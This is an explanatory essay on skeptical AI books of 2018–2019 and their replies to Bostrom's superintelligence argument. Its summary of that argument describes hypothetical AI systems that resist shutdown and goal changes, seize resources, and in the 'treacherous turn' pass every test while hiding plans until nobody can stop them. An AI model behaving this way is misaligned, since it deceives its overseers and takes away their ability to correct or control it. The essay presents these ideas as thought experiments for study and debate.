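# The skeptical popular AI books of 2018–2019 and their answers to fears of superintelligence

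## What the warnings said, and the books that answered them

In 2018 and 2019, five books for general readers took up the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day surpass human beings and escape their control. The books were Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's *Rebooting AI*, Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* and Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. The six skeptics who wrote them disagree on much, but all doubted that superintelligent AI was a serious danger or a near one. They were writing against risk proponents such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Risk proponents often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of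 human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Nor does the scientific community, which is not integrated enough to count as one intellect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, unlike an ordinary program, which does one.

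The worry is older than either term. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, traced it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people would feel "greatly humbled" by thinking machines even if they could still cut the power. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

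### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gathered these ideas into a single case in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Cut down to its frame, the argument runs:

1. Machines may come to match people in general intelligence and then exceed them, perhaps quickly.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals. A very able system could aim at almost anything.
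3. Most goals, whatever they are, give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. A badly stated goal, pursued by a system far abler than people, could therefore end in catastrophe.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, did not commit to a date for the first step, human-level machine intelligence. He reported surveys of experts whose combined median estimates gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. "Human-level" here meant able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He warned that the samples were small and, despite his reputation for predicting imminent doom, thought the experts had put too little weight on late dates. The same experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought an early arrival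 was likelier than they did, partly because of Good's feedback loop and partly because of the physical advantages of computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. A very quick rise of this kind is called a fast takeoff, or "foom".

The second step is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* two years before the book. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he held that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The idea has a precedent in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom's case did not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral truths, and whoever fully grasps them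 obeys them, a system could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine the goal they wanted. Bostrom suspected that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would be easier to build than a benevolent one.

The third step, the instrumental convergence thesis, starts from the fact that some means are useful for nearly every goal. A system with a goal that reaches into the future can do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with almost any project. Even a system with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips,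 could keep acquiring equipment to recheck its count, as long as the checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. Bostrom attached limits to the thesis. A system might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, and seizing resources may not be worthwhile where rivals of similar power already hold them. His reasoning is strongest for a single system with no serious rival.

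So the fourth step needs a premise about power as well as premises about goals. An analysis of the book on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) lists three theses supporting Bostrom's argument, one of which is that the first superintelligence, by being first, could obtain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) maps the argument premise by premise, and the corresponding premise is that such a system could gain control of any resource on Earth, including people. Betz states the conclusion as existential catastrophe being a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, where "default" allows that people could prevent it.

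Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose an outcome depends on *n* things that a system can influence, but the system's objective includes only *k* of them. In a comment that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, he observed that the system will often push the others to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of them for a slight gain in the things its objective includes. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from technology, illustrated the point with a household robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the family cat because its objective includes taste and protein but not the cat's safety. This is called misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals that differ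 from what its designers or users want.

Two obvious replies are to test the machine first and to switch it off if it misbehaves. Bostrom anticipated both. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being helpful, so it does well on every test, and its results improve as it becomes more capable. Once it is capable enough, it realizes that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully, and it may hide this idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. It was a thought experiment that nobody could have tried on any machine then in existence. In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off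 switch. He answered that people foresee threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence would. He concluded that no confinement could be trusted for long and that the machine would have to share human values, a problem he described as difficult but probably solvable.

### Paperclips and King Midas

Two stories carried this argument to people who never opened the book, and the skeptics aimed much of their fire at them.

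The paperclip story appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake and produces a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. The story is an illustration rather than a forecast. The goal is deliberately pointless, which removes hatred, ambition and every other human motive from the plot. People are still a possible obstacle to such a machine and a supply of raw material, and steps two and three are enough to produce the disaster.

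King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Bostrom used the myth in his TED talk to illustrate what happens when someone gives a powerful process a misconceived or poorly specified goal. Russell has drawn the same comparison, and in a set of slides he put Midas beside a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The paperclip story is about how far an absurd goal can carry an able system, but Midas's wish seemed sensible to him and still left out nearly everything he cared about.

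People disagree about how literally to take such stories. In the same talk, Bostrom described a machine that has the goal of making people smile and attaches electrodes to their facial muscles. He granted that things would presumably not go wrong in that particular way, and called his cases "cartoon examples". He wanted listeners to remember the rule behind them, that anyone who sets a very powerful system to maximize something had better define that thing to include everything they value.

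### How the warning reached the public

*Superintelligence* became a best-seller in 2014, although The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as a "dense meditation". Famous admirers helped, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, according to Wilks. Musk called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking warned that it could "spell the end of the human race". Pinker quotes both remarks in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book in Popular Science. He also complains there that "techno-philanthropists" had paid for institutes to look for new ways the world might end, and lists Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. More popular books followed, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017. Newspapers preferred stories about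 killer robots. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells Russell's story of guessing, off the record at a World Economic Forum meeting, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. In under two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* had published the remark online with pictures of Terminators. The researchers' requests were milder than the headlines. In a comment on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Russell said that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

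### What AI could do in 2018 and 2019

The skeptics wrote during a boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Engineers show such a network an example, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the strengths of its internal connections to reduce the error. The network learns from millions of these repetitions rather than from rules the engineers write. From 2012 on, these networks dominated the main contest in labeling photographs, and within a few years their error rate on that test fell below the usual estimate for a person.

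The most famous moment of the boom came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In 2014 Bostrom had noted that Go programs played like very strong amateurs and were improving by about one rank a year, a pace at which they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In February 2019 the laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network trained on some eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could produce several paragraphs of fluent English, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and, as OpenAI admitted, sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

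The systems' weaknesses were as obvious as their feats. AlphaGo could only play Go. Pinker cites a program that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and game-playing programs that were completely thrown off by a slight change in the scoring rules. No system had common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and cause that humans use without noticing.

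Bostrom would have agreed with most of this. In 2014 he wrote that essentially every AI system then in use was narrow, and that common sense and language understanding were among the hard problems still unsolved. He also reported that many researchers thought a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would be at most a short step from general intelligence. The two camps saw existing machines in much the same way but disagreed about what they implied for later ones.

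### The five books and their four objections

| Book | Author | Published | Thesis in one line | Place of superintelligence in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enlightenment Now* | Steven Pinker, cognitive psychologist | February 2018 | Reason, science and humanism have made life better by almost every measure | A passage in the chapter on existential threats |
| *AI Superpowers* | Kai-Fu Lee, computer scientist and technology investor | September 2018 | China now rivals the United States in AI, and lost jobs are the crisis to prepare for | A passage |
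| *Rebooting AI* | Gary Marcus, psychologist and entrepreneur; Ernest Davis, computer scientist | September 2019 | Deep learning alone will not produce AI that people can trust; machines need common sense | Passages |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | October 2019 | AI systems perform impressively without understanding what they are doing | Passages in the prologue and the last chapter |
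| *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* | Janelle Shane, optics researcher and blogger | November 2019 | AI goes wrong in strange ways because it is too simple to grasp what people want from it | Brief remarks |

None of the five is mainly about superintelligence, and none answers Bostrom step by step. Russell's *Human Compatible*, which did make the danger its main subject, came out in October 2019, in the same season as three of them. The skeptics' nearest thing to a full reply is an older and much shorter piece, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book from the autumn it reached American shops. Davis, who thanked Marcus for his comments, judged the early chapters the best survey of their material he had seen and thought the rest seriously flawed.

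The skeptics' objections fall into four kinds, and each strikes the argument in a different place.

- Not soon. Mitchell, Lee, and Marcus and Davis all stress how far the machines of their day were from general intelligence. This bears on the timing of step one. It leaves the other steps standing for whatever machine eventually arrives.
- Not coherent. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could climb past people, and Davis had complained in 2014 that Bostrom treated it as one quantity with almost no ceiling. If they are right, step one is confused, and so is the near-limitless power that step four requires.
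- Not dangerous if truly intelligent. A machine clever enough to remake the planet, Pinker argues, would be clever enough to know what its owners meant by "make paperclips". Marcus and Davis hold a more guarded version, in which common sense has to be built first. The target here is the passage from step three to step four.
- Not the most important problem. Lee puts jobs first, and Shane the faulty systems already in use. Dihal, reviewing Russell, wished that more people would write about algorithmic injustice. This objection is about where attention should go, and someone who accepted all four of Bostrom's steps could still raise it.

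A reader can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others. Davis thought in 2014 that a general AI was "potentially dangerous" and did not object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence, but he expected no need for them in the foreseeable future. Pinker thinks the idea of such a danger is muddled, regardless of when general AI might arrive. Fast progress in AI would therefore seriously weaken Davis's reason for calm, but Pinker could still maintain that a smarter machine would be better at working out what people want.

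## Melanie Mitchell: machines do not understand, and superintelligence is far off

Melanie Mitchell decided to write her book after a meeting that confused her. In 2014 some of Google's AI staff invited Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), to the company's California headquarters, and he asked Mitchell to come. She had been his doctoral student and was by then a professor of computer science at Portland State University. Hofstadter told the engineers that AI terrified him, and Mitchell (2019) titled her prologue "Terrified".

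Hofstadter's fear had little to do with Bostrom's. According to excerpts from Mitchell's book on Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, he feared that intelligence, creativity, emotion and perhaps consciousness would prove too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in people would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". He was not worried that AI would become too smart or too malicious. In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, an October 2019 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Mitchell discussed the example of EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that used fairly simple statistical pattern matching to write music in the style of Chopin and others. When Hofstadter presented one of its pieces to theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, they could not tell it from the real Chopin.

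The engineers were untroubled, though they too thought human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell shared neither the terror nor the optimism, because she thought it very unlikely that human-level AI was near. In her book, she tries to find out how much progress AI had really made.

### What the networks had learned

The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells one of Mitchell's stories, about a graduate student who trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It seemed to work, but when he looked more closely, he found that the network had learned to put pictures with blurry backgrounds in the animal category. Nature photographers focus on the animal and leave the background blurred, while the landscapes in his collection were sharp all over.

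The network had learned to associate blurry backgrounds with the label "animal", which worked well enough in training. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls this "shortcut learning". A system learns statistical associations in its training data that lead it to correct answers, sometimes for the wrong reasons. An ordinary test may not expose the shortcut. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the animals in them also have blurry backgrounds, so the network scores well. But it would fail on a sharp picture of a dog in a kitchen.

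Mitchell thought such failures were common. In one experiment she described to Carroll, researchers trained a network to recognize fire trucks and then edited the pictures so that the trucks were upside down, sideways or in the sky. The network misclassified them, although a person would still see a fire truck. Other researchers changed a few pixels in a photograph of a school bus, too slightly for anyone to notice, and an image classifier labeled it an ostrich. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book by the software developer Warne, classifiers could also be 99% certain that a picture resembling random noise showed a particular object. Such results led Mitchell to ask what the networks had learned, if not the concept their designers intended.

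She also thought that naming the objects in a picture was only a small part of seeing. The book includes a photograph of a woman in camouflage with a dog, a suitcase and a "Welcome Home" balloon. Most people would recognize the scene at once as a soldier's return. In *Ten Years Away*, a review for Skeptic magazine, Kassan reports that Microsoft's CaptionBot repeatedly failed on the photograph and that his own Google image search found only the dog.

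Mitchell used a game-playing program to show that a machine can play well without understanding the game, although games seemed to be the best evidence for the optimists. DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, had trained a network to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and by trial and error it became better than any person. Another group then moved the paddle up two pixels, and the program could no longer play. Mitchell argued that it had never formed the idea of a paddle as an object. It had learned what to do when certain pixels lit up, and moving the paddle changed which pixels lit up.

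Mitchell wrote that "the lowest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo", because nothing AlphaGo had learned was useful to it outside Go. She also thought DeepMind had understated how much human help its programs needed, since people had chosen the search method and tuned the network's settings.

On language, Mitchell discusses question answering and translation. She uses test questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to. In one, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup "until it was full", and the program must say what was full. Changing "full" to "empty" changes the answer from the cup to the bottle. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, but anyone who has poured a drink knows it. The best program at the time got 61% of such questions right, while guessing would have got about half.

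Machines still made headlines by passing the human score, which usually came from workers hired online, on several widely used tests of reading and question answering. Mitchell replied in her 2021 paper that those tests measured only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and that many of them allowed shortcuts much like the blurry backgrounds. A high score on a reading comprehension test was therefore weak evidence that a machine understood what it read. She still holds that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, according to an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

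Translation programs represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it in large amounts of text. "Hamburger" ended up close to "cheeseburger" and "hot dog" because all three appear near the same words. One network turned a sentence into a pattern of numbers, and a second network turned the pattern into a sentence in the other language. Nothing in this procedure depended on a hamburger being food. Mitchell thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines could ever match people at translation or reading comprehension by learning only from online data, without really understanding the language. This is the riskiest claim in the book, because it rules out a particular method and anyone could test it by giving that method more data.

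### What she means by understanding

Mitchell does not define understanding precisely, and she says that nobody has a good definition of intelligence either. Much of what she means by understanding is common sense. A driver who sees a snowman beside the road knows that it will not cross, and one who sees a dog on a leash knows roughly how far it can run. She told Carroll that self-driving cars lacked such knowledge and often braked for things that a person would not consider obstacles. Knowing facts would not be enough, because a person who understands something can also recognize it in a new form. Mitchell regards this ability to make analogies as the root of having concepts. People who know what a bridge is, for example, easily understand the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan or bridging the gender gap.

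Her doctoral work tried to study this ability on a small scale. The book gives a puzzle from it. If the string abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt, because they see the last letter being replaced by its successor in the alphabet. Someone could also answer pqrd, on the rule that the last letter becomes a d. Or, if the rule is that every c becomes a d, pqrs stays the same because it contains no c. All three answers fit the example, yet people agree remarkably often. Mitchell wanted to know how they arrive at the right level of abstraction, where "right" means little more than the level people actually choose.

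Mitchell's 2021 survey of the field, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, includes a harder puzzle. If abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? Advancing only the last letter, as before, gives ppqqrrst, which looks wrong. The string seems to be made of pairs. If each pair plays the role of a single letter in abc, both letters of the last pair should advance, giving ppqqrrtt. Hofstadter calls this shift from one concept to a related one, under pressure from the situation, "conceptual slippage".

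Copycat, the program that he and Mitchell wrote to solve these puzzles, has four parts:

- A network of concepts, such as "successor" and "group", holds what the program knows about letters.
- A workspace holds the strings, along with whatever structure the program has found in them so far.
- Many small agents look for relations and groupings in the workspace, and build them up or break them down.
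- A "temperature" measures how well the current structures fit together. While it is high the agents act more or less at random, and as it falls they become more consistent.

Suppose an agent working on ppqqrrss happens to link the two p's. This activates the concept "group", which triggers more agents to look for groups, so they soon find the other pairs. The program therefore changes its description of the string while still working out how the string corresponds to abc. Mitchell thinks describing the string and finding the correspondence cannot be separated. An alternative approach, the Structure-Mapping Engine, starts with descriptions that a person or another program has prepared, which in her view leaves out some of the most important work.

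Bongard problems, which the book also uses, pose a similar challenge in pictures. Mikhail Bongard published a hundred of them in 1967. Each has six frames of simple shapes on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find what distinguishes the two sets. For example, each frame on the left might contain one large and one small object, and each frame on the right two small ones. The sizes, shapes and positions vary from frame to frame, so the solver has to ignore nearly everything except the one relation that matters. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) quotes Hofstadter's view that skill at these problems lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence ...". Mitchell's survey describes a program from 2006 that worked from the raw images and reliably solved about ten of Bongard's hundred. A program from 1996 had solved 41, but people had first translated each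 picture into logical statements, so the program didn't have to interpret the images itself.

Copycat did not understand much either. As Mitchell acknowledges, its developers supplied its concepts by hand and it could not learn new ones. It shows what using concepts flexibly might involve, but it does not show whether a network trained on enough data could acquire the same flexibility without anyone designing it in. Mitchell doubted that one could, though in 2021 she said researchers were still debating the question.

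### The argument against superintelligence

On October 31, 2019 (Santa Fe Institute, *New book*, 2019), The New York Times published Mitchell's essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, which she had partly adapted from her book. Mitchell was replying to Stuart Russell, who had asked in the same newspaper what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. She objected that this machine was an impossible combination of traits. In her view, Russell, Bostrom and the rest of what she called the "superintelligentsia" had imagined a mind more general and flexible than a person's, with the speed and precision of a computer but no common sense.

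Mitchell described human intelligence as a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. She expected a generally intelligent machine to be similar. Its objectives would develop together with its other qualities as it lived in human society and culture, so nobody would "insert" them. By the time it was capable enough to manage the climate, it would also have the values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist", and these would restrain how it pursued its goals.

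This argument attacks the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell named as her target in the 2021 paper. Bostrom had claimed only that high intelligence and a foolish goal could in principle go together. Mitchell answered that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from emotion and culture. She cited research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. The brain structures used in thought have rich links to those that control the senses and movement, and people describe abstract things in physical terms, such as a "high" price or a "close" friend. This evidence about humans makes it plausible that human reason could not have developed without human feeling, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that engineers build in some other way. Mitchell's conclusion in the paper is suitably modest. She writes that it is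 "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated.

Mitchell's account of goals also has a difficulty. If a machine picks up its objectives from its surroundings and its designers cannot simply put them in, the designers have less control over those objectives than Russell supposed. Mitchell found this reassuring because she expected machines to acquire common sense and decent values together. Someone who doubts that the two come together could accept the rest of her account and be more worried than before.

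Mitchell also suggests that people's mental shortcomings may be part of what makes them intelligent. She took the idea from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not". The neurons in a human brain perform fast and complicated calculations, but a person can't use them to add up a grocery bill, because the conscious self works with whole concepts and has no access to individual neurons. This is fortunate, since a mind aware of every neuron would be overwhelmed. An intelligent program might be in the same position. Its circuits would add quickly, but the program itself might not, because it would think of the number three with all the associations that slow a person down.

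If Hofstadter is right, a superintelligence cannot simply combine human understanding with a computer's speed, because understanding may slow it down. Carroll suggested the obvious solution of giving the machine a subroutine for arithmetic. Mitchell agreed that people could give it a calculator, but said that the machine would not feel that the calculator was part of itself. That may be true, but it matters little to the argument about danger. A person with a calculator adds fast enough for any practical purpose, and a machine connected to its tools far more tightly than a person is to a keyboard would have most of the advantage that Bostrom described. Hofstadter (2001) recalled that he had made such predictions in a section of his book called "Ten Questions and Speculations", and he looked back on it under the heading "How Young I Was, and How Naive".

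### What she argued and what she only believed

Mitchell's claims are not equally well supported. Experiments that other researchers could repeat support her claim that the systems of 2019 were brittle. Work in psychology and neuroscience supports her claim that human intelligence is integrated, although psychologists disagree about how much of thought depends on the body. She acknowledged that her suggestion about shortcomings was unproven ("I can't prove it"), but she believed that general intelligence could not be isolated from all these apparent weaknesses, "either in humans or in machines that operate in our human world". She needs this belief to rule out Bostrom's machine, because the rest of her argument shows only that such a machine would be hard to build.

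Her estimate of the timing has less support than its wording implies. The essay says in a parenthesis, without a calculation or a survey, that generally intelligent AI "will take many decades, if not centuries". Her later paper reports that the median AI researcher in surveys from 2016 and 2018 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, which is sooner than she thought likely. She had reason to distrust such forecasts, because Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and similar predictions had failed ever since. Mitchell thought that researchers kept mistaking success at a narrow task for progress toward general intelligence. She liked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison with someone who climbs the tallest tree around and claims to be closer to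 the moon. But the failed forecasts show that experts are bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which is a reason to doubt her forecast too.

Mitchell told Carroll that she thought of people as "kind of fancy machines" and knew of no intrinsic limit on what other machines could do. She was less sure about superintelligence, because she did not know what it would mean. In her view, animals have the abilities that suit their way of life, and a machine might understand quantum mechanics better than any physicist without being more intelligent in every other respect. In the book's last chapter, she wrote only that she did not believe superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon".

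### The harms she put first

Mitchell wrote that superintelligence should be "far down the list" of near-term worries about AI. Her main concern was that people would give machines too much autonomy without knowing where they would fail. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". A network that has learned to recognize blur gives no warning that it will fail on a sharp photograph, and a network that drives a car may also fail without warning.

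Banks were already using algorithms to decide who got a loan, and others were using them to decide who qualified for food stamps. Commercial face recognition made more mistakes with Black people than with white people, because its designers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. Attempts to remove such biases had limited success, and removing too much bias made the systems less accurate. Mitchell also worried about surveillance, the loss of privacy, faked videos, and hackers who might trick a self-driving car the way researchers had tricked image classifiers. She was less alarmed about jobs. Asked whether AI would cause massive unemployment, she answered "I don't know", but guessed that it would not.

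The Monitor's reviewer was almost surprised to learn at the end of the book that Mitchell was herself trying to give computers common sense and a humanlike ability to make analogies. If these are what machines lack, success would remove her main reason for thinking superintelligence is far off. She told Carroll that her aim was to understand intelligence, not to build smarter machines for their own sake.

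## Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis: common sense would make AI both capable and safe

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis agreed with Mitchell that the machines of 2019 did not understand what they were doing, but they also had a plan to fix this. Marcus had sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016, and Davis, who taught at New York University, had spent decades trying to give computers common sense. In *Rebooting AI* they argued that engineers should build common sense into machines, which would make them both more capable and safer. They did not object to the goal of general intelligence. Shortly before the book came out, Marcus said on the podcast Voices in AI that he saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't be as resourceful as MacGyver, the television hero who escapes from locked rooms with whatever is lying around. He thought the field was pursuing that goal with the wrong methods.

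### Three gaps

The book blames three gaps for the distance between what people expected of AI and what it could do.

Marcus and Davis use the term "gullibility gap" for people's tendency to assume that a machine that does something humanlike has a humanlike mind. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* (2022), Marcus gave the example of ELIZA, a program from 1965 that posed as a therapist. It only matched keywords, but some users thought they were typing to a living person and told it about their private lives. He thought the same thing had happened to the Google engineer who claimed that LaMDA, the company's language model, was sentient. This tendency makes people's impressions of intelligence weak evidence, but it doesn't prove that any particular impression is wrong, so Marcus and Davis also had to look at how the machines worked.

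The illusory progress gap is the mistake of treating success on an easy problem as progress on a hard one, which Mitchell also complained of. In the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis (2019) discuss Watson, the IBM program that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Almost 95% of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson could often win by finding the right page. They also tried Talk to Books, a Google service that one news site said would "answer any question" by reading thousands of books. It represented each sentence in 100,000 books as a list of numbers and returned the twenty sentences whose numbers were closest to those of the question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two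 did, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. A person who knew the story would have answered Judas all three times.

The remaining gap is between a system that usually works and one that people can rely on. Marcus's example on the podcast was a robot that lifts an elderly man into bed and gets it right 90% of the time. A program that recommends books can be wrong one time in ten without doing much harm, but a robot that fails that often would drop people. Open settings make the problem worse because they keep producing situations that the designers never tested. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes a reading program that correctly identified John Elway as the 38-year-old quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in a "Champ Bowl", the program changed its answer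 to Jeff Dean.

### The wallet in *Farmer Boy*

The book's most detailed example comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street. His father guesses it belongs to a Mr. Thompson, so Almanzo finds him in a store and asks whether he has lost a wallet. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the bills twice and says with relief that none of the money is missing.

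Why did Thompson slap his pocket? Wilder doesn't explain, but nearly every reader knows. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Until Almanzo speaks, Thompson assumes that his wallet is in his pocket.
2. The question makes him realize that it might not be.
3. The money matters to him, so he wants to find out immediately.
4. He can feel a wallet through the cloth of a pocket, so he slaps the place where he keeps it.
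5. He feels no wallet and concludes that he has lost it.

This reasoning uses a good deal of knowledge that the passage doesn't state. People can drop things without noticing, they often carry wallets in their pockets, and they urgently check an important belief once they have reason to doubt it. Readers also adjust easily when the facts change. They wouldn't expect Thompson to jump if Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, and they would be puzzled if Thompson had been robbed at knifepoint and hadn't noticed that his wallet was gone.

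In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the story to a leading reading program on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The program correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and it wrongly said that Thompson had found the wallet. Four questions about one story are too few to measure how well the program reads, but the errors suggest that it wasn't following the plot.

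Marcus and Davis thought that deep learning handled such stories badly because it had no direct way to work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. It also had nowhere to store background knowledge and did not keep track of a situation as it changed. Even the word "not" caused trouble. When asked for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not a McDonald's, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, listed three McDonald's. An ordinary program could solve this by listing nearby restaurants and removing every McDonald's, but deep learning had developed around avoiding such operations.

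Older AI methods, in which programmers wrote the rules and facts themselves, could handle lists and logic but were poor at learning. A programmer might write a template that recognizes "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" as a statement of distance. The template won't match if someone writes instead that the moon "lies roughly 240,000 miles away from the earth". Earlier researchers tried to make computers understand stories by writing down what happens in, for example, a restaurant. They eventually gave up because the work required too much knowledge of too many kinds.

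### Joining the two methods

Marcus and Davis wanted a hybrid model that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules and stored knowledge. The networks would recognize images and learn from data, and the symbols would let the system apply a rule to cases unlike any in its training.

Marcus's 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a simple network trained to return whatever number it receives, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*. The numbers are in binary, and the training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. The network copies new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but when it receives 1111, it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would see that every digit should be copied, and a program with the explicit rule "return *x*" would also get it right, because *x* can stand for any number. Marcus claims only that some kinds of network have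 this problem, so the example doesn't show what larger or differently built networks can learn.

Marcus and Davis also wanted to build some knowledge into AI before any learning began. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, their September 2019 essay in the *New York Times*, named three basic concepts: time, space and causality (Marcus and Davis, 2019). They had searched Google for "Did George Washington own a computer?", and none of the first ten results gave the right answer. Anyone who knows when Washington lived and when computers were invented can work it out by placing both facts on a single timeline. On the podcast, Marcus traced the idea of built-in concepts to Immanuel Kant and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who has argued that children start life with some such knowledge. The wallet story also requires knowledge of people, including what they want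 and mistakenly believe.

A system would use this knowledge to build what psychologists call a cognitive model, an internal record of who and what is in a situation and how they are related. Marcus compares it to a video game, which keeps track of each character's location, health and possessions and updates them after every move. On the wallet story, a hybrid model would work roughly as follows:

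1. One component, probably using neural networks, turns Wilder's sentences into statements about who did what.
2. The system opens a record for each person and object. The wallet's record places it with Almanzo, while Thompson's record says that he believes it is in his pocket.
3. When Almanzo asks his question, the system changes Thompson's belief from "in my pocket" to "possibly lost".
4. It applies stored rules about how people check important beliefs and how they feel for objects through cloth, and so explains the slap.
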